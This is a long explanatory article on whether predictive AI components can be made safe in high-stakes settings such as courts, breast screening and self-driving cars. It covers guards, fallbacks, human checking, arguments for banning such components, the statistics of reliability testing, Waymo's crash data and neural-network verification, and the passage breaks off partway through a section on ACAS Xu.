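# Predictive AI in high-stakes work: whether it can be made safe, and what backup and human checking it needs

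## What is a predictive component, and when are the consequences serious?

Predictive AI is software that estimates an answer from patterns in past data. Hospitals use it to look for tumours in X-ray images, lawyers to draft documents, utilities to forecast when equipment will fail, and carmakers to recognise pedestrians. The software usually sits inside a larger system of ordinary code, machinery and people. The predictive component is the part that makes the estimate. Its output (a label, score, forecast, text or action) is learned from data rather than derived from a rule known to be correct. Some estimates are wrong, and often nothing in the output shows which ones. Where a wrong output can kill someone or take away their liberty, engineers and regulators disagree about whether the system should include a predictive component at all and, if so, what safeguards it needs.

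### Fitting a model to examples

A conventional program follows instructions that a person wrote. The textbook *Machine Learning in Production* illustrates what engineers expect of such code with a function that computes tomorrow's date. For every date, the new day of the month must be either 1 or one more than the old day. Engineers would not accept a function that broke this rule on even 0.001 per cent of inputs. A single violation is a bug, and a programmer can look for the faulty line and fix it.

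*Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (2018), a study of how the car industry's software safety standard fits learned software, raises the question "what is the specification for recognizing a pedestrian?" A specification states what a correct or safe output is, precisely enough to check an output against it. Written rules only partly capture a category like "pedestrian", so developers instead train a model on examples to find pedestrians in camera images.

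Training works roughly as follows. Developers collect images, people label them, and the developers set up a model with millions or billions of adjustable numbers, its parameters. An algorithm then changes those numbers, step by step, to reduce the loss, a measure of how far the model's outputs lie from the labels. For n examples with inputs x₁ … xₙ and labels y₁ … yₙ, the algorithm searches for the parameters θ that make the average loss small:

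(1/n) · Σ L(f_θ(xᵢ), yᵢ)

This expression includes only the n examples, so it puts no condition on the model's output for the next image. The US National Academies' committee report *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) notes that training rarely brings the loss to zero, and that even zero loss on the training images would guarantee nothing about the model's outputs for images it receives in use. Statistical theory gives bounds on the loss for new data, but they rest on assumptions that don't hold in practice.

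A training set can't serve as the specification, according to *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software*, because it covers only the cases somebody collected, while a specification covers every possible case, perhaps infinitely many. Developers can still write partial specifications. They can require that a cancer model give the same result when someone crops the image slightly, or that a credit model never lower a customer's limit because the customer's income rose. For a few simple models, they can prove that such a rule always holds. More commonly, according to *Machine Learning in Production*, developers measure how often a model breaks the rule and treat the result as another accuracy score.

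A learned component therefore has an error rate. On ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, an error rate of 5 per cent counts as excellent, while the target in software safety standards is a failure rate below one in a billion for critical subsystems. The National Academies compare these figures, which differ by a factor of fifty million. But the figures measure different things. Many mislabelled photographs would harm nobody, and a subsystem can contain much besides the model.

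The rate also holds only for inputs like those in the test. A model can fail on unfamiliar inputs, and existing methods have trouble detecting them. It can also fail on inputs that look familiar to a person. In one demonstration, researchers altered a photograph of a school bus so slightly that people saw no difference, but an image model labelled it an ostrich.

The legal boundary is slightly different, so whether the European Union's AI Act covers a component doesn't determine whether it is predictive. The Act leaves out software that runs only on rules written by people, and the European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) describe a prediction as an estimate of an unknown value from known ones. Yet the guidelines count a medical expert system as AI even if it reasons from rules that doctors supplied. They also exclude a forecast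 that simply uses last week's average temperature as tomorrow's, although that forecast is an estimate and can be wrong.

### Labels, texts and actions

Predictive components differ in what they put out, and this affects how anyone might check them.

A classifier assigns a label to an input, such as "tumour" or "pedestrian". A risk score is a number, such as the estimated chance that a transaction is fraudulent. Neither a label nor a score has any effect until a person or a system acts on it, and someone has to choose the score above which the system acts. The European Commission gives the example of recruitment software that suggests a candidate. The suggestion is a recommendation while a person evaluates it, but it becomes a decision once the system applies it automatically, even if the model has not changed.

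Generative models produce text, images, code or plans. A large language model learns by predicting the next word from the words before it, and it writes by repeating that prediction. Developers usually add some randomness, so the same request can produce different answers. Such a model can also hallucinate, or present false content as fact. The National Academies mention medical summaries that contained made-up information, stated with confidence. These errors can be harder to spot than a classifier's wrong label from a short list, because a false sentence may appear among many true ones in the same fluent style.

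A learned controller outputs an action. Developers often build one by reinforcement learning, in which the software tries actions, receives a numerical reward or penalty, and gradually settles on a policy, which maps the observed situation to the next action. In a drone race, such a controller beat the Swiss champion by half a second. The National Academies report that the human champions then easily outperformed it on a slightly altered track because its training had not carried over. AI agents combine these types. They often use a language model to choose the steps and other software to carry them out, so the generated text has the effect of a controller's command.

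### Serious consequences

The National Academies define a safety-critical system as one whose failure can harm its users, the public or the environment, and they define risk by how often a harm occurs and how severe it is. No system has zero risk, so engineers call a system safe when its risk falls below a level that society tolerates. That level depends on the setting, so the same aircraft may face different limits in commercial and military service. The 2022 fatality risk on commercial jets, 0.11 per million flights, gives an idea of how strict a limit can be. At that rate, a person could fly every day for about 25,000 years before a fatal accident.

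These definitions come from engineering and centre on physical damage. The term "serious-consequence use" is somewhat broader and covers any use in which one undetected error can cause death, injury, loss of liberty or livelihood, or failure of an essential service. This includes uses in courts and benefit offices as well as in reactors and aircraft.

How serious an error is depends on what the model is used for, not on the model itself. The same language model, with the same error rate, can draft a wedding speech or a petition for a prisoner's release. The textbook chapter *From Models to Systems* describes tax software that estimates a customer's chance of an audit, where a rough figure is good enough for most people. Seriousness also depends on whether the error goes undetected. An error caught in time leads to some extra work and perhaps some expense, so it matters a great deal where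 in the process the harm occurs and how long people or machines have to catch the error before then.

### Three example pipelines

The first example is a court brief, the written argument that a party files with a court. A lawyer describes the case to a language model, which is the predictive component, and receives a draft. The draft may cite a precedent that does not exist, or a real one with an invented ruling. These errors cause harm only when the lawyer files the brief and the court relies on it or strikes it out, and the client loses a claim or stays in prison. The lawyer usually has days between receiving the draft and filing it, which is enough time to look up every citation.

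Breast screening programmes take X-ray images, called mammograms, of women who have no symptoms. A model scores each image for signs of cancer, and radiologists use the score when they decide whom to call back for further tests. The model is the predictive component, and the harm comes from wrong recall decisions. A wrong decision can falsely reassure a woman who has a tumour, or cause a healthy woman worry and perhaps a needless biopsy. Staff may have only hours to decide, and no alarm prompts them to recheck the image if they miss a tumour. The error rate can also change from clinic to clinic. The National Academies point to studies of another kind of scan, magnetic resonance imaging, in which models trained on particular scanners lost accuracy on images from other machines.

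In a self-driving vehicle, a wrong prediction can lead to a collision within fractions of a second. At 50 kilometres an hour, a car covers almost 14 metres every second. Cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser light) feed a perception model that labels the objects around the car and forecasts their paths, and a learned controller uses the result to steer and brake. The vehicle thus has two predictive components, and the controller can respond sensibly to the label it receives even when that label is wrong. In 2018 an autonomous Uber car struck and killed a pedestrian who was walking a bicycle across a road at night in Tempe, Arizona. According to the crash investigation that the National Academies summarise, the car's perception system had switched between "vehicle", "bicycle" and an unknown object, which delayed the braking.

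### Guards, fallbacks and checks

The main forms of protection are easier to see in a smart toaster, an example that *From Models to Systems* takes from Geoff Hulten. A learned model chooses how long to heat the bread. Better training will make burnt toast rarer, but the model could still choose a time long enough to start a fire. The designer can therefore add a few lines of ordinary code that cap the time, a temperature sensor that stops the heating above a threshold, and a thermal fuse, a cheap part that cuts the power when it overheats. With these protections, the toaster may still burn the toast, but it will not burn down the kitchen.

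The time cap is a guard, a separate mechanism that inspects each proposed output or action and blocks those outside its limits. It specifies only how long is too long, which is much easier than specifying what makes good toast. A fallback is whatever takes over when the main component fails or a guard blocks it. It may be a simpler system, a manual procedure or a safe state, which for the toaster is "off". The National Academies' *Making Machine Learning Safer in High Stakes Settings*, a plain-language summary of the committee's report, calls for the same pair in larger systems, with something that detects a likely mistake and a more reliable backup to switch to. In a design that engineers call runtime assurance, an unverified component acts only while a guard permits it, and a verified fallback is ready to take over.

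Redundancy means having more than one way of doing or checking a task, so that one failure does not cause harm. If the toaster's sensor breaks, the fuse still works. But if the time cap and the sensor's cut-off run on the same chip, one crash disables both (a common-cause failure) and leaves only the fuse. Learned models can also fail together, since models trained on the same data often make similar mistakes.

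Human verification also needs some independence. The person checking must compare the output with separate evidence and have the time and authority to reject it. For example, a lawyer verifies a brief by opening the judgment it cites; finding the draft persuasive is not enough. For industrial plants, the US and Australian cyber security agencies, CISA and ASD's ACSC, suggest in *Principles for the secure integration of artificial intelligence in operational technology* that operators be trained to test an AI system's output against vibration, temperature or voltage readings, or against their own senses. Automation bias, people's tendency to accept a machine's output without enough independent checking, weakens all such arrangements. In the vehicle, there may be no time for a person to check anything, so a guard has to be a machine.

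### When stopping is not safe

Some systems, such as a toaster, can be made safe by switching them off. This doesn't work for an aircraft in flight or for a hospital ward, where patients need their drugs and ventilators even when the software fails. Engineers have terms for these situations, but *A Taxonomy to Unify Fault Tolerance Regimes for Automotive Systems* (Stolte, Ackermann and colleagues, 2021) found that these terms were widely used in work on automated driving without agreed definitions. Roughly, a fail-safe system responds to a fault by moving to a harmless state, a fail-degraded system keeps working with reduced performance, and a fail-operational system keeps performing its function.

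Whether a system can safely be switched off depends on the moment and on what else is available. A lawyer can discard a bad draft days before the deadline without harming the client, but an hour before it, having no brief may itself lose the case. A car can often stop safely on a quiet street, but stopping on a level crossing or in the fast lane of a motorway may be the most dangerous thing it could do. A screening clinic can switch off its model only if it still employs enough radiologists to read every image. CISA and ASD's ACSC warn that industrial plants may lose their fallback more gradually, as staff who rely heavily on AI lose the manual skills they would need during an outage. Systems that must keep working therefore need a fallback that can do the essential part of the job, which costs far more than an off switch.

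### Three answers

One response to the danger is to keep learned estimates out of serious-consequence uses and rely on people and on software that can be shown to be correct. The software engineer David Parnas has proposed a rule of this kind. Its defenders have to say what would replace the predictive component. *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (2024), a survey of protective mechanisms for autonomous systems, holds that in many such systems only machine learning can solve essential perception tasks. If so, removing the component means giving up the driverless car or the urban drone. Lawyers prepared briefs and radiologists read mammograms without AI, so the alternative in those cases is familiar.

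Another approach is to make the component reliable through better data, better training, wider testing and, where possible, proof. If this worked, the rest of the system could stay simple. But it is hard to show that errors are rare enough across all the conditions of use, including those nobody thought to test. The National Academies committee considers it essentially impossible to close the gap to present safety standards with statistical learning alone.

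A system can also use the component without depending on it to be right, if guards, fallbacks and human checks limit the harm from wrong outputs. *Planning for Mistakes*, another chapter of the same textbook, starts from this position and treats every learned model as an unreliable part, so the safeguards around it must be reliable. A guard must recognise a dangerous output without solving the problem that made a learned model necessary, the checks must not fail in the same cases as the model, and the fallback must take over in the time available, which may be days, hours or a fraction of a second.

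## Why do some engineers want these components kept out?

David Parnas learned about AI in the 1960s from some of the field's founders, and he disliked their habit of trying a program out and fixing it when it failed. In *The Real Risks of Artificial Intelligence* (2017), he objects to heuristics, which are rules of thumb based on experience, with no theory behind them. He argues that people can use them safely because most people will ignore a rule of thumb when following it would be stupid, but a computer simply follows its program. He therefore wants computers to run only programs that engineers can show to be correct in every situation. He thinks machine learning does not meet that standard because it can fail in unusual situations.

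### Parnas's rule

Parnas allows heuristics in some programs, and names two acceptable uses in the slides for his 2018 talk, *My Concerns About Artificial Intelligence*. He states as a commandment that a program may use a heuristic only if its results would still be correct when the heuristic produces a bad choice.

A learned model can be used to choose among solutions that are all acceptable. Suppose a hospital needs a night rota in which every ward has a qualified nurse and nobody works two shifts in a row. Ordinary code can generate rotas that meet both conditions, and a learned model can pick the one that staff will probably like best. If the model picks badly, some nurses will be unhappy, but the rota will still meet both conditions.

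The other is speeding up a search that will either find a solution or establish that there is none. The code works through all possible rotas, and the model only suggests which to try first. Good suggestions might cut the wait from an hour to a few seconds and bad ones lengthen it, but either way the code finds a valid rota if one exists. According to the slides, the heuristic must also not change the result. A deadline can break this condition. If the program has to stop after a minute, whether it finds a rota may depend on the model's suggestions, and an empty result no longer proves that no valid rota exists.

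Parnas's rule also allows a predictive component if something reliable checks all of its output, though he does not discuss this case. A language model could write the whole rota, and a few lines of code could reject it if a ward lacked a nurse. Mathematicians can let a language model write a proof because a proof checker, a program that verifies every step, will reject an invalid one. The answers that pass are as trustworthy as the check, however bad the model is. But this works only if someone can write the check and the system can cope when the model produces nothing that passes.

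The rule is hardest to apply to perception, because nobody has a complete specification of "pedestrian" to write into such a check. Parnas suggests changing the task so that the computer doesn't have to recognise anything. People can tell an 8 from a B but cannot explain how, and the rules that early researchers collected by interviewing readers failed in tests. But a computer that produces a document can pass on the text itself, so nobody needs to recognise the characters. Parnas also describes a research laboratory that tried to replace the assistants who fetched tools on an assembly line. No vision program could find the right tool in a heap, so the laboratory had the workers hand each tool to the robot, which put it away and recorded where it was.

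This works where the designer controls the surroundings, but a carmaker cannot arrange for every pedestrian to carry a transmitter, and a tumour has no machine-readable copy. Under Parnas's rule, people would keep doing such tasks.

In 2017 he cited the distorted-letter puzzles on websites as evidence that machines could not read well. Software can now solve those puzzles, but better accuracy would not satisfy him either, because he also thinks programs that almost always work can be the most dangerous. Users come to depend on them, and may then miss a failure, or notice it and have no way to carry on without the device. That last risk is a reason to keep a fallback ready, whether or not the component stays.

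### Unfamiliar situations

Mary "Missy" Cummings, an engineer who studies how people supervise automated systems, thinks that learned models lack a kind of reasoning that safety requires. In *Rethinking the Maturity of Artificial Intelligence in Safety-Critical Settings* (2021), she distinguishes bottom-up reasoning, which builds a picture of the world from sensor data, from top-down reasoning, which fills gaps in that picture from experience and expectation. A driver uses top-down reasoning to infer where a lane marking runs when snow covers half of it. A vision model relies on learned associations between patterns of edges and labels, so it can fail when snow or a branch alters the pattern. In one experiment, four black and white stickers made an algorithm misclassify a stop sign as a 45-mile-an-hour speed limit sign.

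Cummings ranks driving tasks by how much uncertainty they involve, from skills (staying between lane lines) to rules (stopping at a stop sign), knowledge (recognising a stop sign behind leaves) and expertise (making sense of several contradictory signs). In her view, machine learning does well at skills when the sensors are good, but it cannot supply the judgement that the harder tasks need. She gives the example of a driverless shuttle in Las Vegas in 2017. A lorry backed slowly towards it, and the lorry driver expected the shuttle to back up too, as a human driver would have done. The shuttle had no rule for this situation and could not reverse, and the vehicles collided.

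In 2021 she recommended substantial human oversight, but conceded that demanding perfection could mean losing benefits, such as those of slow shuttles in protected areas. Her 2025 position paper for the NeurIPS machine-learning conference, *Prohibiting Generative AI in any Form of Weapon Control*, argues that generative AI should have no part in controlling or guiding weapons until researchers can model and predict its hallucinations. She applies the same standard to every system whose failure could injure or kill someone.

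Cummings wants engineers to know when hallucinations are likely, because she does not expect anyone to eliminate them. For instance, if shadows in tunnels made a car's vision system report objects that were not there, the car could brighten its headlights in tunnels. She thinks that without such knowledge, human oversight cannot make generative AI safe in a weapon. Operators who receive a lot of false information under time pressure become overloaded, which makes automation bias more likely.

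Some of her evidence is out of date. She reports that GPT-4, a language model from 2023, made workable plans in only about 12 per cent of attempts, but later models plan far better. She also treats all neural networks as if they give different outputs for the same input, although a trained classifier normally gives the same output every time. Neither point undermines her main demand, because a lower error rate does not help an operator identify which outputs are wrong.

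People make mistakes too, and they would have to do the work if these components were banned. In US crash reports on self-driving cars, Cummings finds that about 10 per cent of crashes followed a missed object and about twice as many followed braking for an object that did not exist. These figures don't include a crash rate per mile, so we can't tell from them whether human drivers would have done better. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several US cities, reports far fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers have. If Waymo is right, removing the predictive component from its cars would lead to more injuries. The disagreement is partly about what counts as safe, because Waymo relies on its average crash record while Cummings wants to know in advance when the system will fail.

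She acknowledges that a ban also slows learning. Nobody knew how common phantom braking was until the cars were on public roads, and she doubts that developers could make generative AI fit for weapons through simulation alone. She proposes a national research programme on hallucinations, and physical ranges for testing systems in rare conditions without endangering the public. She expects the ranges to be very expensive.

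### Improvement without guarantees

In *Making Machine Learning Safe for the World*, a report for the New Lines Institute, a US think tank, Carchidi (2026) argues that language models have improved without becoming dependable enough to work unsupervised where a failure could do harm. The clearest evidence comes from a test called Blocksworld, in which the model must write a sequence of moves that stacks blocks in a required order. Researchers at Arizona State University found that GPT-4 solved about 35 per cent of the problems. OpenAI's o1-preview, released in September 2024, solved 97.8 per cent, but only 23.6 per cent of longer problems that needed at least 20 steps. Fast Downward, a conventional planner that searches by explicit rules, solved every problem in both sets, faster and more cheaply.

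The models in this comparison are now old, so their scores are a poor guide to what current models can do. The test also favors the conventional planner, because Blocksworld comes with a complete description of the blocks and the permitted moves, while no such description exists for a busy street. But where one does exist, the result supports Parnas, because an engineer who can use a planner with guaranteed answers has little reason to trust a language model's plan without checking it.

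Carchidi considers the objection that learned components will always make errors, so designers should isolate them from the rest of the system. He replies that the parts of a system have to exchange data, so one error-prone part threatens the whole. If designers isolate the component until nothing critical depends on it, they lose much of its benefit. The size of this loss seems to vary. In the hospital rota, the model can save hours of work or please the staff even though no patient's safety depends on its choice. In a car, most of the benefit comes from the perception itself, so isolating it would leave little.

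He recommends research rather than a ban, with the US government coordinating $1.5 billion of work over five years on neuro-symbolic AI, which combines learned models with explicit rules and logic. Cummings argued in 2021 that combining the two would not solve the problem, because both kinds of AI break down in unfamiliar conditions and neither can reason from context.

### Networks that engineers cannot verify in parts

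Engineers usually make a large program trustworthy by building it from smaller parts. They can test a braking routine on its own or prove it correct, and colleagues who reuse it need to know only what it does. Eerke Boiten, a professor of cyber security at De Montfort University, argues that this method fails for large neural networks. A formula describes each artificial neuron exactly, but the formulas and the connections between neurons explain little about what the whole network does. Boiten probably overstates the lack of structure, since researchers have found parts of networks that respond to particular concepts, but nobody can yet verify a large network piece by piece.

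Engineers can therefore only test the network as a whole, and Boiten lists several reasons why such tests are weak. Engineers cannot try every input because there are far too many. In ordinary software, they can measure how much of the code their tests have exercised, but this measure is meaningless for a neural network because the whole network takes part in every computation. If the output is partly random, one correct answer shows that the network can answer correctly but is little evidence of how often it will. Retraining the network to fix one error can introduce others elsewhere. Boiten concludes that professional responsibility requires engineers to avoid such systems in any serious application.

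European rail engineers describe a similar difficulty in CENELEC's *Railway Applications* (2026), a draft amendment to their software standard. They normally break a system's requirements down into requirements for each component and verify the software at every stage. With machine learning, they cannot trace a requirement to a component. In *Functional Safety and Oracular Subsystems*, Ladkin (2024) calls it an open question how engineers could verify machine-learning subsystems in safety-critical use.

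Nobody can verify a radiologist part by part either, so hospitals rely on examinations and supervised practice. But colleagues can question a radiologist about a diagnosis, and one radiologist's blind spot affects one clinic's patients. If a hospital chain installs the same model everywhere, the model's blind spot affects patients at every hospital in the chain.

Boiten also accepts that neural networks may have a limited role in larger systems if the rest of the system can reliably detect and manage their errors. He thinks they may also suit uses such as weather forecasting, where people have always expected probabilities.

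### Forecasts that nobody can check

*Against Predictive Optimization* (Wang, Kapoor and colleagues, 2023) examines systems that use machine learning to predict an outcome for an individual and then base a decision about them on the prediction. In a pre-trial risk score, for example, a model estimates whether a defendant will be rearrested or fail to appear in court, and a judge may use the estimate when deciding on detention or bail. The researchers found 47 possible examples of such systems and studied eight closely, including tools for hiring, lending and child protection.

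A radiologist who doubts a cancer score can study the image again or order a biopsy, because the patient either has a tumour already or doesn't. A court can't check in the same way whether a defendant will commit a crime next year. A reviewer can correct errors in the criminal record behind the score and can disagree with the result, but the reviewer's view is also a forecast, as is a second model's output. The usual kind of backup therefore has no outcome to compare the forecast with when the court decides.

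Waiting to see whether a prediction was right works only in some cases. If a court releases a defendant, the outcome may become known, but if it detains them, nobody finds out whether release would have been safe. In lending, the company Upstart likewise has repayment data only for people who received loans. Existing treatment can also hide a risk. Wang and colleagues describe a hospital model that learned that asthma patients were less likely to be readmitted. These patients had done well because doctors often sent them to intensive care, where they received better treatment.

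When researchers have been able to measure the accuracy of these tools, they have often found it poor. COMPAS, a risk tool that US courts use, had access to 137 facts about each defendant, but a simple formula using two facts did nearly as well, as did people with little or no expertise in criminal justice. Epic, a healthcare software company, claimed that its warning tool for sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection, scored between 0.76 and 0.83 on a common measure of accuracy, where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. After hundreds of hospitals had adopted the tool, a 2021 study found that it scored 0.63.

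An accurate forecast can still lead to a bad decision. Setting a higher bail because a model predicts reoffending may itself make reoffending more likely. Models also predict recorded events, such as arrests, rather than crime itself, and arrests depend on whom the police choose to stop. Wang and colleagues identify seven such flaws and argue that technical fixes cannot remove them. They would treat each of these systems as illegitimate unless its developers show otherwise.

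People also make forecasts when they decide without AI, and Wang and colleagues accept that human judgement is inconsistent, expensive and biased. A judge's hunch about reoffending is no easier to check than a score, so the difficulty of checking is a reason not to base the decision on any forecast, whoever makes it. Some of the researchers' alternatives need no forecast. A college could draw lots among applicants who meet a minimum standard, and a court could help defendants attend their hearings instead of penalising those who seem likely to miss them. These options change the task, as the robot did when it put the tools away itself. The researchers accept that lotteries may not suit bail decisions. They also accept that a flawed system might be legitimate if every alternative, including shutting it down, would cause other serious harm.

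### What a ban would cover

Proposals to remove predictive components differ in how much they forbid and for how long. A total ban would keep the components out of all uses with serious consequences. Boiten's conclusion comes close to this, with an exception for errors that the surrounding system can manage. A total ban is easy to understand, but it would forbid the rota model as well as the pedestrian detector, even though a mistake by the rota model cannot leave a ward without a nurse.

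A ban can also last until the technology passes a test. Cummings proposes a ban of this kind, and so does the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society, a professional association for people who study how humans work with machines. In *The AI Danger In the Making* (2026), the society asks the US Congress to prohibit AI in critical applications such as aviation, healthcare and power systems unless it has appropriate safeguards and has passed careful testing. The tests would cover whether the people monitoring the AI can detect and respond to its errors. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, applied a similar condition to his company's models. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026), he refused to let the US military use them in fully autonomous weapons because current models were not reliable enough, but offered to help improve them. The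 Pentagon wanted permission to use the models "for any lawful purpose", according to Fortune's *Pentagon brands Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei a liar with a God complex* (2026).

A requirement for "appropriate" safeguards could mean almost anything until a regulator defines the term. Cummings's condition is stricter, but she says no reliable method yet meets it, so her temporary ban could last a long time.

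Removal from the decision path is narrower, because people can still use a model to prepare the work, but the model has no control over what the system does in operation. The European rail draft makes a similar distinction. It keeps the standard's existing restrictions on machine learning in safety functions that run in service, and gives separate guidance on AI tools that help engineers write requirements, code and tests. Under that guidance, engineers should, for example, record which version of a tool's model and data they used.

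Errors can still reach the railway through faulty code or a missing test, so someone has to check what the tools produce. Checking may not be enough in hazard analysis, where engineers work out how a system could cause harm. In *Managing the risks of genAI through a safety-critical lens*, Alexander (2026) points out that the list of hazards is less valuable than the understanding engineers gain by compiling it, and that nobody can judge this understanding from the list alone. Alexander, who lectures at the University of York, would allow generative AI to control safety-critical behaviour directly only after long research and agreement on standards. For other high-risk uses, such as summarising medical results, he wants organisations to build a wider system around the model that catches its failures or limits the resulting harm.

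## Can the component itself be shown to be reliable enough?

A ban that lasts until a component passes a test, like the one Cummings proposes, needs a practical test. The simplest test is to run the component on many cases and count its failures. Developers can also try to prove that certain wrong outputs never occur. Or they can let the component decline cases it would probably get wrong, so it only has to be reliable on the rest.

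### How many tests are enough

Suppose a model fails on a fraction p of all cases, and each test case is an independent draw from the cases it will meet in use. The chance that it passes n tests in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. A tester who has seen n passes and no failures can rule out a failure rate of p or worse, with 95 per cent confidence, once that chance has fallen to 0.05:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p

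The approximation works because ln(0.05) is close to −3 and, when p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p.

To show that a cancer model misreads fewer than 1 scan in 10,000, a hospital needs to test it on about 30,000 scans without a single error. If the model misreads one, the number needed rises to about 47,000. A national screening programme has that many scans, but it may need years of follow-up to learn which of the women it cleared were healthy.

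The most critical subsystems have a target failure rate of one in a billion per hour. For that rate, the same formula gives 3 billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years. The NASA engineers Butler and Finelli did a similar calculation in their 1993 paper *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, for software with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. On average, testers would wait more than a million years for the first failure. Running 10,000 copies at once would cut the wait to 114 years.

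They also examined a possible shortcut, which is to extrapolate how the failure rate falls as programmers fix each bug that testing uncovers. In one experimental program, the rate fell from 98 per cent of inputs after the first repair to less than 0.1 per cent after the sixth. But on that trend, programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years. Neural networks may not follow such a trend, because retraining has the side effects that Boiten describes.

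Testing is more practical for systems that receive few inputs. Butler and Finelli calculated that if a system gets one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, testers could reach the same target in 1.3 years. A model that reads scans is closer to this case than a flight controller is, because developers can run it on thousands of stored images overnight. But they still need the right answer for every image, which usually takes far longer to obtain than the model's output.

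Littlewood and Strigini (1993) show in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* that if an engineer starts with no particular view of the failure rate, and a system has run for t₀ hours without failing, the chance that it will run for another t hours without failing is t₀/(t₀ + t). After 1,000 hours without failure, the chance of another 1,000 is only one half. An engineer who wants to claim much more needs other evidence.

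The same arithmetic applies to ordinary safety-critical software, yet scheduled air travel is remarkably safe, as Strigini (2025) points out. Engineers relied on detailed requirements, code inspection, checks at every stage of development and experience with similar systems, rather than testing an airliner's software for 3 billion hours before its first passenger flight. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* reports that IEC 61508, the general international standard for safety-related electronics, recommends statistical testing but warns that very high reliability is very difficult to demonstrate this way. A neural network has no complete requirements and no readable code, so its developers have to get more of their evidence from tests than other engineers do.

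Test results also become weaker evidence when the model or the mix of cases changes. If developers retrain the model, its failure rate changes by an unknown amount, and the old results support the new version only as far as someone can show that the two versions behave alike. A new mix of cases can weaken the evidence just as much. Suppose that 300 of the hospital's 30,000 scans came from women with breast implants, and the model read all of them correctly. For that group, the results rule out only failure rates above 1 per cent. At a clinic where half the patients have implants, the same results support a claim of about 1 error in 200, which is fifty times weaker than the hospital's 1 in 10,000.

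According to Dietterich's *Integrating machine learning into safety-critical systems* (2025), bounds from statistical theory don't help with such a change. If the cases in use cluster where the training data were thin, the error can be arbitrarily large.

### What Waymo's mileage can and cannot support

Waymo's driverless taxis have produced one of the largest public test records for a system that depends on learned components. By June 2026 they had driven more than 270 million miles with nobody at the wheel. According to company figures reported in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026), they had 82 per cent fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers would have had, and 95 per cent fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths.

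The reduction in injury crashes is too large to be luck. In data covering 220.6 million miles to March 2026, Waymo reports 0.71 injury crashes per million miles, against 3.91 for human drivers. That is roughly 157 crashes, where human drivers would have had about 860 over the same distance. The reduction was 96 per cent at intersections but 48 per cent for rear-end crashes. Waymo counts every crash regardless of fault, and a car can do little to avoid being hit from behind.

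The human crash rate is harder to establish. Waymo takes it from police reports in the areas where it operates, adds an estimate of unreported injury crashes, and gives more weight to the districts where its cars drive most. It could not adjust for the time of day, although crashes are more frequent late at night. The human rate also includes drunk and tired drivers. Including them is reasonable for estimating how Waymo's arrival affects safety on a city's roads, but a sober, attentive driver would be harder to beat.

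An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body that insurers fund, found 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers over roughly 50 million miles, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). ABC7 San Francisco's *Study finds lower crash rate for Waymo vehicles in San Francisco* (2026) reports that the reduction was 76 per cent in Phoenix and 71 per cent in Los Angeles but only 35 per cent in San Francisco. In Waymo's own analysis, San Francisco has the largest reduction in injury crashes of any city, at 90 per cent. The studies cover different distances and don't seem to count the same crashes, so the percentages are not directly comparable. Both find fewer crashes in every city they cover, but the size of the benefit depends partly on the method and remains uncertain.

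Deaths are so rare that the mileage supports a much weaker conclusion about them. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration estimates that US roads had about 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles in 2024. Kalra and Paddock calculated in *Driving to Safety* (RAND Corporation, 2016) that a driverless fleet would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show that it was no more deadly than human drivers. Waymo has now driven about that far. With no deaths in 270 million miles, we could be 95 per cent confident that the rate was below 1.1 per 100 million, barely under the national average. One death would raise that limit to about 1.8.

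At least one fatal crash has involved a Waymo. In January 2025, a speeding car in San Francisco hit a row of stopped vehicles, including an empty Waymo, and a person in another car died. Waymo did not cause the crash, but a comparison that ignores fault has to include it. The national average is also only a rough comparison, because it covers rural roads and freeways as well as city streets.

To show that its death rate is 82 per cent below the average, Waymo would need about 1.4 billion miles without a death. Its cars drove about 50 million miles in the spring of 2026, and at that rate it would take more than five years. By then the company will have changed the software many times. Sataua reports that Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), made this objection to the existing record, because the cars on the road today may differ from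 those that drove many of the miles. Still, the record for serious injuries makes a lower death rate plausible. By March 2026 the cars had been in about three crashes with a serious injury or a death, whereas human drivers would have had about 50.

The record also applies only to the places where the cars drove. They drive on urban roads that Waymo has mapped in advance (Quartz, 2026), in cities without much snow. The figures for human drivers leave out freeways, and California barred the driverless cars from freeways in November 2026.

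The mileage also doesn't give a failure rate for the predictive component. Waymo's vehicles carry several kinds of sensor, and remote staff can help when a car has trouble. If the perception model mislabels a cyclist and another part of the system brakes in time, the error doesn't appear in the crash statistics. Dietterich describes an even less visible case, in which a pedestrian jumps out of the way and the car records that it kept the required two metres' distance. The mileage is therefore good evidence for the safety of the whole service in its present cities, but weak evidence that the same model would be safe in a vehicle with fewer safeguards.

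### Proving properties of a network

Tests cover the inputs that someone tried, while a proof can cover every input in a whole region. The engineer chooses a region X of possible inputs and a set Y of acceptable outputs, and a program called a verifier tries to establish that

for every x in X, f(x) is in Y

where f is the trained network. Many of the networks that engineers verify use a simple unit called a ReLU, which leaves a positive number unchanged and turns a negative one into zero. If the verifier fixes which units are passing numbers on and which are giving zero, the rest of the network is a linear function and easy to check. But 300 units have up to 2³⁰⁰ such combinations. Verifiers therefore calculate upper and lower bounds for each unit over the whole region. This often settles a unit's state, and the verifier splits the problem into separate cases only where the bounds are too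 loose. In the end it proves the property, finds an input that breaks it, or runs out of time.

The standard example is ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for drones. Its advice came from a table that took up about two gigabytes, so researchers trained 45 small networks to approximate the table in a few megabytes. Each network takes five numbers: the distance and direction of the other aircraft, its heading relative to the drone's, and the two speeds. It scores five possible pieces of advice, which are a weak or strong left turn, a weak or strong right turn, and carrying on because there is no conflict.

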